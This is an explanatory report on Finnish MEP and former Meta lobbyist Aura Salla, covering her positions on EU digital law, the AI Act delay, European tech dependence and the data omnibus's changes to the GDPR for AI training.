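# Aura Salla on AI regulation and European competitiveness

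## From the European Commission to Meta and the European Parliament

Aura Salla, born in 1984, is a Finnish politician who has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since July 2024. Her party, the National Coalition Party, belongs to the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). From 2020 to 2023 she ran EU affairs for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Her opinions on digital law matter more than those of most MEPs because since February 2026 she has been one of two members leading Parliament's work on the data omnibus, a bill that would amend the EU's main privacy rules. Other MEPs negotiated the AI omnibus, a bill from the same Commission package that simplified the EU's law on artificial intelligence and became law in 2026.

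### The four laws and how the EU makes them

Most of Salla's work since 2020 concerns four laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use such data, and it may send the data outside the EU only if the data stays protected there. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online platforms handle content and risks to users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms, legally termed gatekeepers, may use their market power. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. It bans a few practices and places the strictest duties on high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive fields such as hiring or credit.

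The DSA and the DMA went through the EU institutions together but do different jobs. Two regulators explained them at a panel in May 2021, according to a transcript from BEREC (2021), the body that brings together Europe's telecoms regulators. Benoît Loutrel of the French media regulator said that platforms had so far regulated themselves, with little credibility, and that the DSA would replace this with legally enforced duties of care and transparency. Annemarie Sipkes of the Dutch competition authority said that the DMA would, for example, stop gatekeepers from combining people's personal data without their specific consent, let users uninstall apps, and let businesses deal elsewhere with customers they had found on a platform. The consent rule directly affects a company such as Meta, which runs several apps and sells targeted advertising.

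Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose laws like these. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decide what changes they want, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. They usually settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission, known as trilogues.

In Parliament, a bill goes first to a committee, which appoints an MEP as rapporteur to draft Parliament's position, seek a majority for it and lead the negotiations with the Council. Rapporteurs cannot impose their views, because other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file and the committee still votes, but everyone else starts from the rapporteur's draft. *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, in The Brussels Times, describes Salla's task as leading the negotiation on behalf of all MEPs.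 She shares it with a co-rapporteur because the bill is handled jointly by the industry, research and energy committee (ITRE), which appointed her, and the civil liberties committee (LIBE).

The time it takes to pass an EU law varies a great deal. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish MEP who was rapporteur for the DSA, recalled in CSIS's *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* that the institutions finished that law in record time because they felt it was urgent. It still took from December 2020 until 2022, which gave companies plenty of time to make their case.

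### Brussels before Facebook

Early in her career, Salla was a speechwriter and political adviser in the Finnish Parliament, then a project manager at the consultancy Recommended Finland, where she specialised in public affairs and EU communications, according to *Aura Salla*, a speaker biography from the Finnish start-up conference Slush. She ran for the European Parliament in 2014 and lost.

The same year, she joined the Commission as a member of the cabinet, or private office, of Jyrki Katainen, a fellow Finn who was vice-president for jobs, growth, investment and competitiveness. In 2016 she moved to the European Political Strategy Centre, the in-house think tank of Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, as a foreign policy and communications adviser working on subjects including disinformation, cybersecurity and hybrid warfare. She also remained active in her party, chairing the National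 Coalition's party council from 2018 to 2020. In 2019 she ran for the European Parliament again but was not elected.

Before joining Meta, Salla had worked for about five years at the European Commission, which writes the first drafts of EU laws, and had also studied it academically. She received a doctorate in political science from the University of Turku in 2021, with a dissertation on how the Commission's role changed during the euro crisis.

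### The Meta years

Salla left the think tank in February 2020 and joined Facebook in mid-May as public policy director and head of EU affairs. Digital Watch's *Facebook’s new head of EU Affairs comes from the EPSC* reported that she led the Brussels policy team's work with the EU institutions for Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and Oculus, the company's virtual-reality business, and that the Commission would examine the move under its staff rules. Bruegel's profile, *Aura Salla*, adds the member states to her brief. The company renamed itself Meta in autumn 2021. She stayed until April 2023, according to *Call to withdraw Aura Sallas appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a letter from watchdog groups objecting to her present role.

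Those three years were unusually busy for EU digital law. The European Commission proposed the DSA in *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)* (2020), dated 15 December 2020, and proposed the DMA alongside it. Both became law in 2022, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Salla had been at Facebook for eleven months, but Parliament and the Council didn't reach a deal until December 2023, eight months after she had left.

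| Period | Salla's post | The four laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Katainen's cabinet, European Commission | Parliament and Council adopt the GDPR (2016) |
| 2016–February 2020 | European Political Strategy Centre | GDPR starts to apply (2018) |
| May 2020–April 2023 | Facebook, later Meta | Commission proposes the DSA and DMA (2020) and the AI Act (2021); DSA and DMA become law (2022) |
| April 2023–July 2024 | Finnish Parliament | Parliament and Council agree on the AI Act (2023) and adopt it (2024) |
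| Since July 2024 | European Parliament | AI Act enters into force (August 2024); the two omnibus bills follow |

The lobbying around the DSA and DMA was heavy. In *‘Create a game changer for the world’*, Walt (2021) cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that the technology industry as a whole spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and had about 1,452 lobbyists. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, told Walt that the pressure had become "extremely intense" and mentioned a dinner invitation from Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs. This gives an idea of the business Salla was in, but doesn't measure her own influence. Politico called her "Zuckerberg's woman in Brussels" at the time, and she told the Finnish newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus in March 2021 that she was in her dream job.

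Facebook's goals for the two laws are well documented, though mostly in company papers and in remarks by Salla's colleagues. Salla ran the firm's EU affairs, but these sources don't prove what she herself thought.

Facebook spoke favorably about the DSA in public. In its preliminary comments, it supported the law's aim of clarifying what platforms are responsible for. Johan Keetelaar, a public policy director at the company, told the May 2021 panel that Facebook had been calling for content regulation for a couple of years and expected both laws to apply to it.

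The company had gone into more detail in its reply to the Commission's consultation on the DSA, which Salla's colleague Anna Helseth submitted in September 2020. Facebook (2020) said that more than 35,000 people worked on safety and security, and that it had acted against 22.5 million pieces of content under its hate-speech policy in three months. It also explained why it could not catch everything. Automated systems struggle to tell a hateful term from a condemnation of that term, they sometimes remove legitimate speech, and many user reports are wrong or abusive. The company added that its rules were global and did not follow any particular country's law. All of this is plausible, and it also suited a company about to face new legal duties, because it supports judging a platform by its systems and effort rather than by each post it misses.

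Geese was more sceptical of the company's interest in content rules. She believed that firms like Facebook were drawing lawmakers' attention to hate speech to keep them from limiting the collection and use of personal data, which would hurt the firms' business model. This is one opponent's reading of their motives, but it fits with the company arguing hardest against the DMA, to which its objections were far more specific.

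In comments to BEREC on the regulation of gatekeepers, Facebook (2021) called the DMA "a completely novel way of regulating large companies" and asked for many changes. The draft law had one list of duties that applied as written and another that the Commission could spell out further for each company. For the first list, Facebook proposed a protected "first attempt". A company would file the measures it had taken in good faith and would be presumed compliant unless the regulator objected by a deadline. A regulator that objected later could order changes but not impose fines. For the second list, the Commission would have to specify what it wanted before it could act against a company, and could not enforce the duties while a request for clarification was pending.

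Facebook also wanted an efficiency defence, which would let companies show that a prohibited practice benefits users or business customers on balance. It asked for exemptions on grounds such as safety. It argued, for example, that a company that finds an account sharing child abuse material on one service should be able to remove that person's accounts from its other services, which requires combining data. It wanted the duties to lapse once a market became competitive, and it warned against overlap between the DMA and existing telecoms law, which already covered messaging services.

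Some of these requests would have made the law clearer for everyone, and Facebook insisted that slow procedures were not in its interest. But most of the requests would have made the Commission wait longer before it could fine a gatekeeper, or given the gatekeeper another argument against a fine. The Commission had designed the DMA to avoid such case-by-case disputes.

A separate dispute under the GDPR, over data transfers to the United States, lasted for almost all of Salla's time at the company. In July 2020, two months after she started, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement many firms had used to send personal data across the Atlantic. The court was concerned that US surveillance law left Europeans without the protection that EU law requires. Facebook relied instead on standard contractual clauses, in which the sender and recipient of the data promise to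 protect it. Facebook's *Securing the Long Term Stability of Cross-Border Data Flows* (2020) reported that by September the Irish data protection authority, which supervises the company in the EU, had opened an inquiry and suggested that such clauses could not in practice be used for transfers to the US. Six months later, Facebook's *Steps We Take to Transfer Data Securely* (2021) described seamless transfers as a "necessary ingredient" of its services.

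In May 2023, just after Salla had left, the Irish authority ordered Meta to suspend the transfers and fined it €1.2 billion. In *Our Response to the Decision on Facebook’s EU-US Data Transfers* (2023), Meta blamed a conflict between American rules on government access to data and European privacy rights, which it said no business could resolve. It also complained that regulators had singled it out for using the same clauses as thousands of other companies. The first point is fair, since only governments can change surveillance law. But EU law makes the company that exports the data responsible for protecting it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also overruled the Irish authority's initial view that a fine was unnecessary.

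Facebook's papers of 2020 and 2021 cover platforms, markets and data transfers but not the AI Act, so they do not show what Salla said or thought about the proposal while she worked for the company. Her statements as an MEP are better evidence of her views on the law.

### Back to elected office

Salla won a Helsinki seat in the Finnish Parliament in April 2023 and held it for just over a year. From October 2023 to April 2024 she also represented Finland in the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and sat on the assembly's legal affairs and human rights committee, according to PACE's *Ms Aura Salla*.

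She won a seat in the European Parliament in June 2024, on her third attempt, with 39,708 preference votes, which Finnish voters cast for a named candidate. Her party colleagues Mika Aaltola and Pekka Toveri received 95,757 and 88,712. Her term began on 16 July 2024. Parliament had already passed all four of the laws described above, most recently the AI Act in March 2024, so she did not vote on the original versions and, as a legislator, can influence them only by amending them.

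Her first committee posts put her only partly in that position. In July 2024 she was a full member of the economic and monetary affairs committee and a substitute on the internal market committee, according to Parltrack's *Aura Salla*, a page on a site that follows MEPs' work. By 2026 she was a full member of ITRE and rapporteur for both a package of simpler defence rules and the data omnibus, according to the European Innovation Council's *Aura Salla*, a biography from the EU's funding body for new technology. She had been appointed to the data bill by 12 February 2026, when Salla (2026), in *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*, gave her role as rapporteur for ITRE. The GDPR is the first law on the bill's list of texts to amend.

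## Her case against overlapping digital rules and dependence on US technology

By the time Salla took on the data omnibus, she had been arguing for more than a year that the EU has too many technology rules and develops too little technology of its own. In an interview with the magazine WIRED in late 2024, she said that layers of digital law burden European companies, while the big American companies find ways around them. She argued that Europe should have built up its own technology industry before trying to restrain anyone else's.

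### Rules first, industry second

A small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants illustrates Salla's complaint about overlapping rules. The firm processes personal data, so the GDPR applies, and hiring is one of the AI Act's listed fields, so its product is also a high-risk system. Each law has its own paperwork and regulators. The same duties cost a firm of twelve people far more per customer than they cost Meta, which can hire a department to handle them.

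Salla made a broader version of the point in Parliament in October 2024, according to a copy of the debate record on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts. She blamed regulatory burden, uncertainty and a lack of capital for driving companies out of the EU. One of her examples was Solar Foods, a Finnish start-up that makes protein from microbes and that she said was struggling with heavy approval processes. Those approvals are for new foods and have nothing to do with the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act, though her complaint may well be fair.

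She criticized the regulators more bluntly in April 2025, the day after the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. Speaking at a conference of the European Policy Information Center, a network of free-market think tanks, she said that regulators "do not always understand what they try to enforce", according to Brussels Signal's *EU ‘doesn’t know what it’s doing with digital laws’*, and that their demands on foreign companies therefore tend to be unclear. She also complained that the industry committee felt shut out. She said that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, had never come to it, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had come but said nothing concrete. Her criticism of the regulators' competence is much harder to check than her specific complaint about access, because none of her quoted remarks identifies a case in which a regulator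 got the technology wrong.

Salla doesn't oppose every digital law. In September 2024 she told Parliament that the DSA could work well if the Commission enforced it on the basis of evidence and kept politics out of it, and she denied that it was a censorship tool. Three months later she called EU digital regulation "powerless" against the security threat from TikTok and said Europe should ban the app until it could be sure that nobody could use it to spread Russian propaganda. In September 2025 she attacked a proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material, arguing that any way around encryption would also help criminals and authoritarian governments. Her views on regulation therefore depend partly on security and privacy, as well as on the cost to business.

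Her opposition to new digital laws has been more consistent. In October 2024 she wanted Parliament to make sure that the incoming Commission proposed none. A year later she criticised the Commission for talking about simplification while planning rules on "digital fairness", and said deregulation was necessary for European sovereignty. She was referring to the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that would cover practices such as manipulative website design. According to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the proposal was expected in the last quarter of 2026, and the European Tech Alliance, whose members include Spotify and Booking, had warned about how another layer of rules would affect competitiveness. This supports Salla's claim that European firms feel burdened. However, an association whose members include Meta and TikTok also opposes the law, so the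 lobbying doesn't show whether European firms would suffer more than their foreign rivals.

Salla has drawn on the Draghi report mainly for its case for investment. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered the report on European competitiveness to the Commission in September 2024. It called for lighter rules and far more investment. In November 2025 Salla cited it in support of a bill on InvestEU that she had negotiated with the Italian MEP Irene Tinagli. Under InvestEU, the EU guarantees part of the risk on loans and investments, which makes banks and private investors more willing to fund companies. The bill added €2.9 billion in guarantees, which Salla expected to bring in more than €55 billion of private investment. That is about €19 for every euro guaranteed, compared with the €17 or €18 she said the scheme had brought in before.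 The €55 billion is still a forecast, and guarantees do little for a company that no lender wants to back. But the bill adds a specific measure to her otherwise vague demand that Europe build an industry.

Robin Berjon, a technologist who advises on digital policy, shares much of Salla's diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), he accepts that European regulation has added complexity faster than it has delivered value. But he argues that competitiveness requires good regulation, because people invest and trade where they can understand the rules, rely on the protections and predict the enforcement. Where they can't, markets default to incumbents that can treat uncertainty as a cost of doing business, according to a summary of the same title by his firm, Supramundane Agency (2026).

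This argument is awkward for Salla because it rests on the same logic as her own. If large companies cope better with expensive rules, they also cope better with rules that keep changing. Deregulation helps small firms only if the remaining rules are clearer than the old ones and stay unchanged for a while. Salla has made a similar point about the AI Act.

### Booking.com and Zalando

Salla has named Booking.com, the Amsterdam-based travel site, and Zalando, the Berlin-based fashion retailer, as likely victims of the DMA. In her October 2024 speech she called Booking a "Dutch digital champion" and repeated its complaint about "dumb" regulation. The complaint came from Booking's chief executive, Glenn Fogel, and Hospitality Today had reported it that June in *Booking.com slams EU over ‘dumb’ regulations* (2024).

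The DMA does bind Booking. The European Commission designated the site's parent company, Booking Holdings, as the seventh gatekeeper on 13 May 2024. But Booking Holdings is an American company with headquarters in Connecticut, and none of the six earlier gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) had a European parent either. This is evidence against the claim that the DMA mostly hurts Europe's own technology companies.

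Booking had until 14 November 2024 to comply with the DMA. Its main problem was the DMA's ban on parity clauses, which stop a hotel from offering a room more cheaply on its own website or through another channel. Isalia Stieffatre of the news service Agence Europe reported that Booking also could not get the same result by other means, such as raising its commission on hotels that charged less elsewhere or removing them from the site. A company that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeat offence, according to Eunews.

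On the day of the deadline, the hotels' European association, HOTREC (2024), urged the Commission to open a non-compliance investigation and put Booking's market share among online travel agencies at more than 70 per cent. HOTREC is an interested party, since its members stand to gain from tough enforcement. Wolters Kluwer's *Booking.com's DMA Compliance Workshop*, an outside commentary, gives its view some support, describing the company's lawyers as repeatedly defending the same solutions at a meeting meant to explain them.

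Salla is right that the law imposed costs on a company with a large Dutch business, but she leaves out the hotels that benefit because they can now set their own prices. They are also European businesses, many of them small, and are the kind of firm she says she wants to help.

Zalando is a weaker example, because it was not a gatekeeper, so the DMA's duties did not apply to it. In April 2023 the Commission named it a very large online platform under the DSA, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which put it under the same strict tier of duties as Facebook. Zalando challenged this in court, arguing among other things that the Commission had counted too many of its customers, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in September 2025. Salla could fairly use Zalando to argue that the DSA treats a clothes shop too much like a social network, but not that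 the DMA harms European companies.

### Delaying the AI Act

Salla has mostly objected to the AI Act's timing and lack of clarity. At the April 2025 conference she said that nobody understood how the Commission would enforce it that August, when its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were due to take effect. Virkkunen had said that the Act didn't concern small and medium-sized firms. Salla replied that such firms work for bigger companies and want to grow. This is a good point, since an exemption that ends when a company grows gives it a reason to stay small.

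In June 2025, when the Commission was still discussing a pause to the AI Act internally, Salla said that a short one might help "get our act together". But she warned against an excessive pause and said that constantly revising the law would create legal uncertainty (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*). Businesses were asking for a two-year pause. In September, Draghi suggested that the Commission consider a pause because of unknown risks (Euronews, 2025), though a Commission official said at the time that the coming simplification package would not completely overhaul the Act.

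The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. Six days later Salla told Parliament that everyone seeking clarity had welcomed the decision to stop the clock. This was an overstatement, because in July more than 50 organisations, including the digital-rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, had warned Virkkunen that a delay would undermine key accountability mechanisms (Kroet, 2025). They were worried about the people these systems affect. A job applicant rejected by such software, for example, gains nothing from its maker having another year to meet the Act's requirements.

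The delay had wide support in Parliament. The two committees in charge approved their version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. Salla's group campaigned for the delay. Its negotiator, the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari, said in the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) that the aim was to give companies more time and support start-ups.

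The resulting law set new dates for the high-risk duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in the Act's listed fields, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Beyond the dates, it banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, it also exempted some systems from automatic high-risk duties where a failure would not endanger health or safety, and it moved enforcement for certain general-purpose systems to the Commission's AI Office. Companies that have just outgrown small-firm status will keep some of the exemptions for small firms. This last change directly addresses the problem Salla raised in April 2025.

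The delays of 16 and 12 months are shorter than businesses wanted, and her other condition, legal stability, was less well met. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the first of the original deadlines, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money needlessly early, while those that had counted on a delay were better off. *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (Table.Media, 2026) reports that industry welcomed the extension and wanted more changes for industrial AI, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection. Two months later, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow and digital-rights groups said it went too far.

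Salla's main point about general-purpose models is that Europe need not compete in them. In *To compete in AI, the EU needs integrated infrastructure*, an opinion piece for The Parliament magazine, Salla (2026) argued that latecomers start that race at a disadvantage and that Europe should concentrate on specialised AI for industry, healthcare diagnostics, legal analysis and research. However, developers often build specialised products on top of general-purpose models, and if those models are American, Europe still depends on US technology. The strategy also makes the high-risk duties more important to her case than the rules for general-purpose models, since those duties cover products such as diagnostic software.

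Salla does not mention severe or catastrophic risks from AI in the opinion piece or in any of her 17 plenary speeches from September 2024 to November 2025. The speeches last a minute or two and keep to the subject of the debate, so her silence is not evidence of whether she takes such risks seriously.

### From partner to rival

Salla's view of American technology companies has changed much more than her view of regulation. In 2024 she said Big Tech should be regulated first in the United States. That November she wanted the EU to strengthen its alliance with the US on the use of data. In December she contrasted the US, which has a data transfer agreement with the EU, with China, which she thought would never have one.

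In February 2025, Salla told Parliament that only China would gain from American restrictions on exports of AI chips to some EU countries. She called the transatlantic partnership vital and asked for a deal that worked for both sides, but added that Europe should not be naive and should consider how ready it was for a trade conflict. At the April conference, she said that European companies lack the behavioural data they need to train AI and rely on the US for it, and that they also "call the US" when they need money.

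By October 2025 Salla was calling the US an "unpredictable transatlantic partner" in her speeches. She wanted Europe to stop handing its data to American and Chinese companies for free, to put European suppliers first in public procurement, and to tax foreign digital companies properly. She said fines on Google and others were "just the cost of doing business for them". The DMA fines of April 2025 partly support her claim, since Apple's €500 million and Meta's €200 million were each well under 1 per cent of the company's annual turnover. But the legal maximum is many times higher, so the small fines are at least as good an argument for larger fines as for a different policy.

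In an opinion piece of April 2026, she wrote that the dependence worried her because Europe's largest banks process transactions through American cloud providers and European hospitals keep patient data on servers subject to US surveillance law. She asked for enforceable commitments on where companies store data, whether their systems work with those of competitors, and fair access. These are regulations, and the last two resemble what the DMA already requires of gatekeepers, so she evidently thinks that the rules she supports can bind American companies.

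Two weeks later Salla, Meta's former head of EU affairs, went much further. According to Gript, a conservative Irish news site hostile to the EU's digital policy, she said at a Politico event in Brussels on 5 May that Europe needed to "get rid of" Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta and focus on its own companies. The date and place match Politico's AI & Tech Week, which the European Internet Forum listed for 5 to 7 May. Gript's paraphrase, that Europe should throw the companies out of the bloc, sounds like a legal ban, but her quoted words are less definite. She spoke of using European technology and trying to "push these companies completely out of this market", which could mean a ban or replacing them through procurement.

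The mood in Brussels that spring helps explain it. Anthropic, an American AI company, had given early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected companies and the US government but not to the EU. At the same event, the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis complained that Europe was "not at the table". In June, Fortune (2026) described Europe as still reeling from being cut off from the model. Washington was also using trade to put pressure on EU law. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that the US tried to tie tariff relief to lower fines on its digital companies and a weaker DSA and DMA, and explicitly asked for an end to the taxes that some EU countries levy on such firms.

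Gript also reported that Salla, when asked, agreed that Europe should answer American pressure on its technology rules with export sanctions on chip manufacturing. "I think we should be much more brutal," she said, and conceded that this might be protectionist.

Europe's obvious source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but it is doubtful that Europe could use it. Tech Policy Press points out that the US government can often decide who gets access to a technology even when it comes from another country, and ASML's best machines depend on a light source made in California. The Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* is more optimistic about the company's value in negotiations. But it also describes how the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China in 2023 under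 heavy American pressure, with little prospect of support from the rest of the EU.

Salla's positions of 2024 and 2026 share the premise that European regulation doesn't change how the American giants behave. In 2024 she said that they worked around the rules, and in 2026 that they were "just fooling around with us" over the DSA and similar laws. If you believe this, you can leave regulation to the Americans or try to do without the companies, and the first option looks hopeless when the US government attacks European rules. Her change of mind is therefore less of a reversal than it sounds. The premise is doubtful, though, because the DMA did make Booking's parity clauses unlawful, whatever the hotels think of the company's compliance since.

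The positions conflict more seriously over timing. In 2024 she complained that Europe had tried to restrain others before it had an industry of its own. Pushing out five companies that run much of Europe's cloud computing, office software and phones before European replacements exist at the same scale would repeat that mistake with worse consequences. The banks and hospitals in her opinion piece would be among the first affected.

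Another problem with her programme is that lighter duties would also help Microsoft and Meta, because the GDPR and the AI Act apply to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based. She has said that deregulation is about giving European companies a level playing field, not about being soft on Big Tech. But as an MEP she has little say over most measures that would single out foreign firms. An EU-wide digital tax needs the unanimous agreement of the member states, with Parliament only giving an opinion, and export controls are a national power.

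## Negotiating the Digital Omnibus: personal data and AI training

As co-rapporteur on the data omnibus, Salla has far more say over the GDPR than over digital taxes or export controls. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* listed her as a notable supporter of reopening the law. Among EU governments, Finland, Poland and the Czech Republic proposed targeted amendments and Germany a more systematic revision, while Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia opposed any reopening.

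The Draghi report gives the idea little support, although the Commission cited the report as a reason to include the GDPR. Digital Watch pointed out that the report mentions the GDPR only twice. Its main criticism is that countries apply the law differently, which is a reason to enforce it more consistently but little evidence that the duties themselves are too heavy.

### What the Commission proposed

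The Commission published the data omnibus on 19 November 2025, the same day as the AI omnibus. The data omnibus would merge most EU data rules into two laws, the GDPR and the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. People could set their cookie preferences once, in their browser. Companies would have to report only the riskier data breaches to the authorities, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The Commission expected the bill to save at least €1 billion a year.

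The Digital Omnibus would change the definition of personal data, on which every duty in the GDPR depends. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, nevertheless told reporters that it was "not a reopening of the GDPR", according to *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission also proposed the bill without a proper impact assessment, a failing that the digital-rights network EDRi criticised in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

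### The hospital and the AI firm

Suppose a hospital wants an AI firm to build a system that spots early signs of kidney disease. The hospital replaces each patient's name with a code, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends the firm 50,000 records. These records are pseudonymised data. The hospital can look up whose record is whose, but the firm can't.

Under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Digital Omnibus*. If a hospital shared patient records with an AI company that had no such means, the records would remain personal data for the hospital, which would still need a legal ground for sharing them. The GDPR would not apply to the company's use of them, so it could train on them without a legal ground of its own,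 and patients could not use the GDPR to ask it for a copy, object or demand deletion. If the company sold the records to an insurer that could match them against its own claims, they would become personal data again in the insurer's hands, but patients might never find out that the insurer had them.

Whether the GDPR applies to a firm's data would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable means of identifying people. A rare diagnosis, a birth date and a postcode can together identify a patient without a list linking records to names, and a firm holding such a record would still have to follow the GDPR. The bill's Article 41a would let the Commission set binding criteria for when the GDPR no longer applies to pseudonymised data.

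The EU's Court of Justice had already moved partly in this direction in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. An EU agency had sent coded comments to a consultancy. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, but that the sender must still inform people of who will receive their data. The hospital in the example would at least have to tell patients about the AI firm.

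The privacy group noyb (2025), analysing a leaked draft, argued that the new definition seemed to go further than the ruling, or to copy only the parts that widened the exemption. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, brought the complaint against Facebook that ended Privacy Shield. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the change and warned that it would significantly weaken data protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

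By July, however, the board had published draft guidelines accepting that whether data are anonymous depends on who is processing them. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, supports the new definition but concludes that the fight over it is now mostly symbolic. He thinks it matters more who writes the detailed criteria, and he prefers the Commission to the board, whose guidance he finds vague. He is probably right that this matters more. But the Commission is also trying to attract AI investment, which gives it reasons to write lenient criteria, just as the authorities that enforce the GDPR have reasons to favor strict ones.

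### Legitimate interest and AI training

When training data do count as personal, asking millions of people for consent is rarely practical, so AI developers rely on another legal ground, legitimate interest, which requires a three-step test.

A Finnish start-up that wants to train a language model on posts from public discussion forums first needs a real and lawful interest, and building a product to sell can qualify. It then has to show that it needs the personal data, which means asking whether licensed text or posts with the usernames removed would be enough. Finally, it weighs its interest against those of the people who wrote the posts, considering whether they expected this use, whether some of them are children, and how much harm could follow if the model repeated what they wrote. If their interests outweigh the company's, it can't go ahead. The start-up does this assessment itself,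 and a regulator may disagree years later.

Companies can already pass this test. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority accepted Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data after Meta improved its notices and made objecting easier, according to IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*. Two days later, a court in Cologne agreed that letting people opt out was enough and refused to block the training.

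The Commission's proposed Article 88c would write this into the GDPR. According to *The EU Digital Omnibuses*, by the law firm Linklaters, legitimate interest would presumptively cover developing and operating AI systems unless people's rights and freedoms override it. For the Finnish start-up, the first step would be almost automatic, but it would still have to show that it needs the data and weigh the effect on the people who wrote the posts.

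Article 88c would also give people whose data is used to train AI an unconditional right to object. Today someone who objects must give reasons connected to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes the change as part of a bargain in which developers get a clearer legal ground and everyone else gets a stronger right to object. That right would be less useful for scraped data, because people can't object to training they have never heard of, and it is hard to remove one person's posts from a finished model.

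Supporters say the clarification is overdue. EAIF (2026), an AI industry group, said that legal uncertainty had directly contributed to European companies' decisions to train models outside the EU, and stressed that the balancing test would remain mandatory. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the new article among the bill's gains. Critics doubt that the test would remain effective. EDRi warned that a case-by-case judgement could turn into a broad permission. Schrems went further, telling The Irish Times in September 2026 that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

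Schrems overstates his case, since the proposal keeps the balancing step. But EDRi's worry is reasonable, because a regulator that wants to stop a company would have to argue against a presumption that lawmakers had written specifically for AI. Regulators with small budgets may not try often.

The Commission proposed a separate exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR bans using such data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. A developer who collects forum posts will inevitably pick up some in which people discuss their depression. The new exception would let developers keep sensitive data that remain in a training set when removing them would take disproportionate effort, provided they stop the data from appearing in the model's output. Barczentewicz argues that without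 it, companies must either filter perfectly, which is impossible, or give up training in the EU. Meta's experience suggests that the choice is less stark in practice, but he is right that the law requires more than a developer can do.

### Salla's case for more data, and Kaljurand's objection

Salla argues for making training easier because European AI firms need more data. In 2025 she said they lacked the behavioural data to train AI, and in committee she has pointed to Europe's lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos is a weak example, because no change to the GDPR would have put Europe on Anthropic's early-access list. A European equivalent of Mythos would help, but Salla has argued that Europe does not need to compete in general-purpose models.

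Article 88c would also do less about the data shortage than Salla suggests. It would let firms use data that they hold or can collect, but it would not supply any. A start-up in Helsinki would gain more than Meta from the legal certainty, but Meta would still have far more to train on, including years of posts from European users. The new definition of personal data fits Salla's strategy better. Diagnostics is one of the fields in which she wants Europe to specialise, and European hospitals hold the records that a European diagnostics firm needs.

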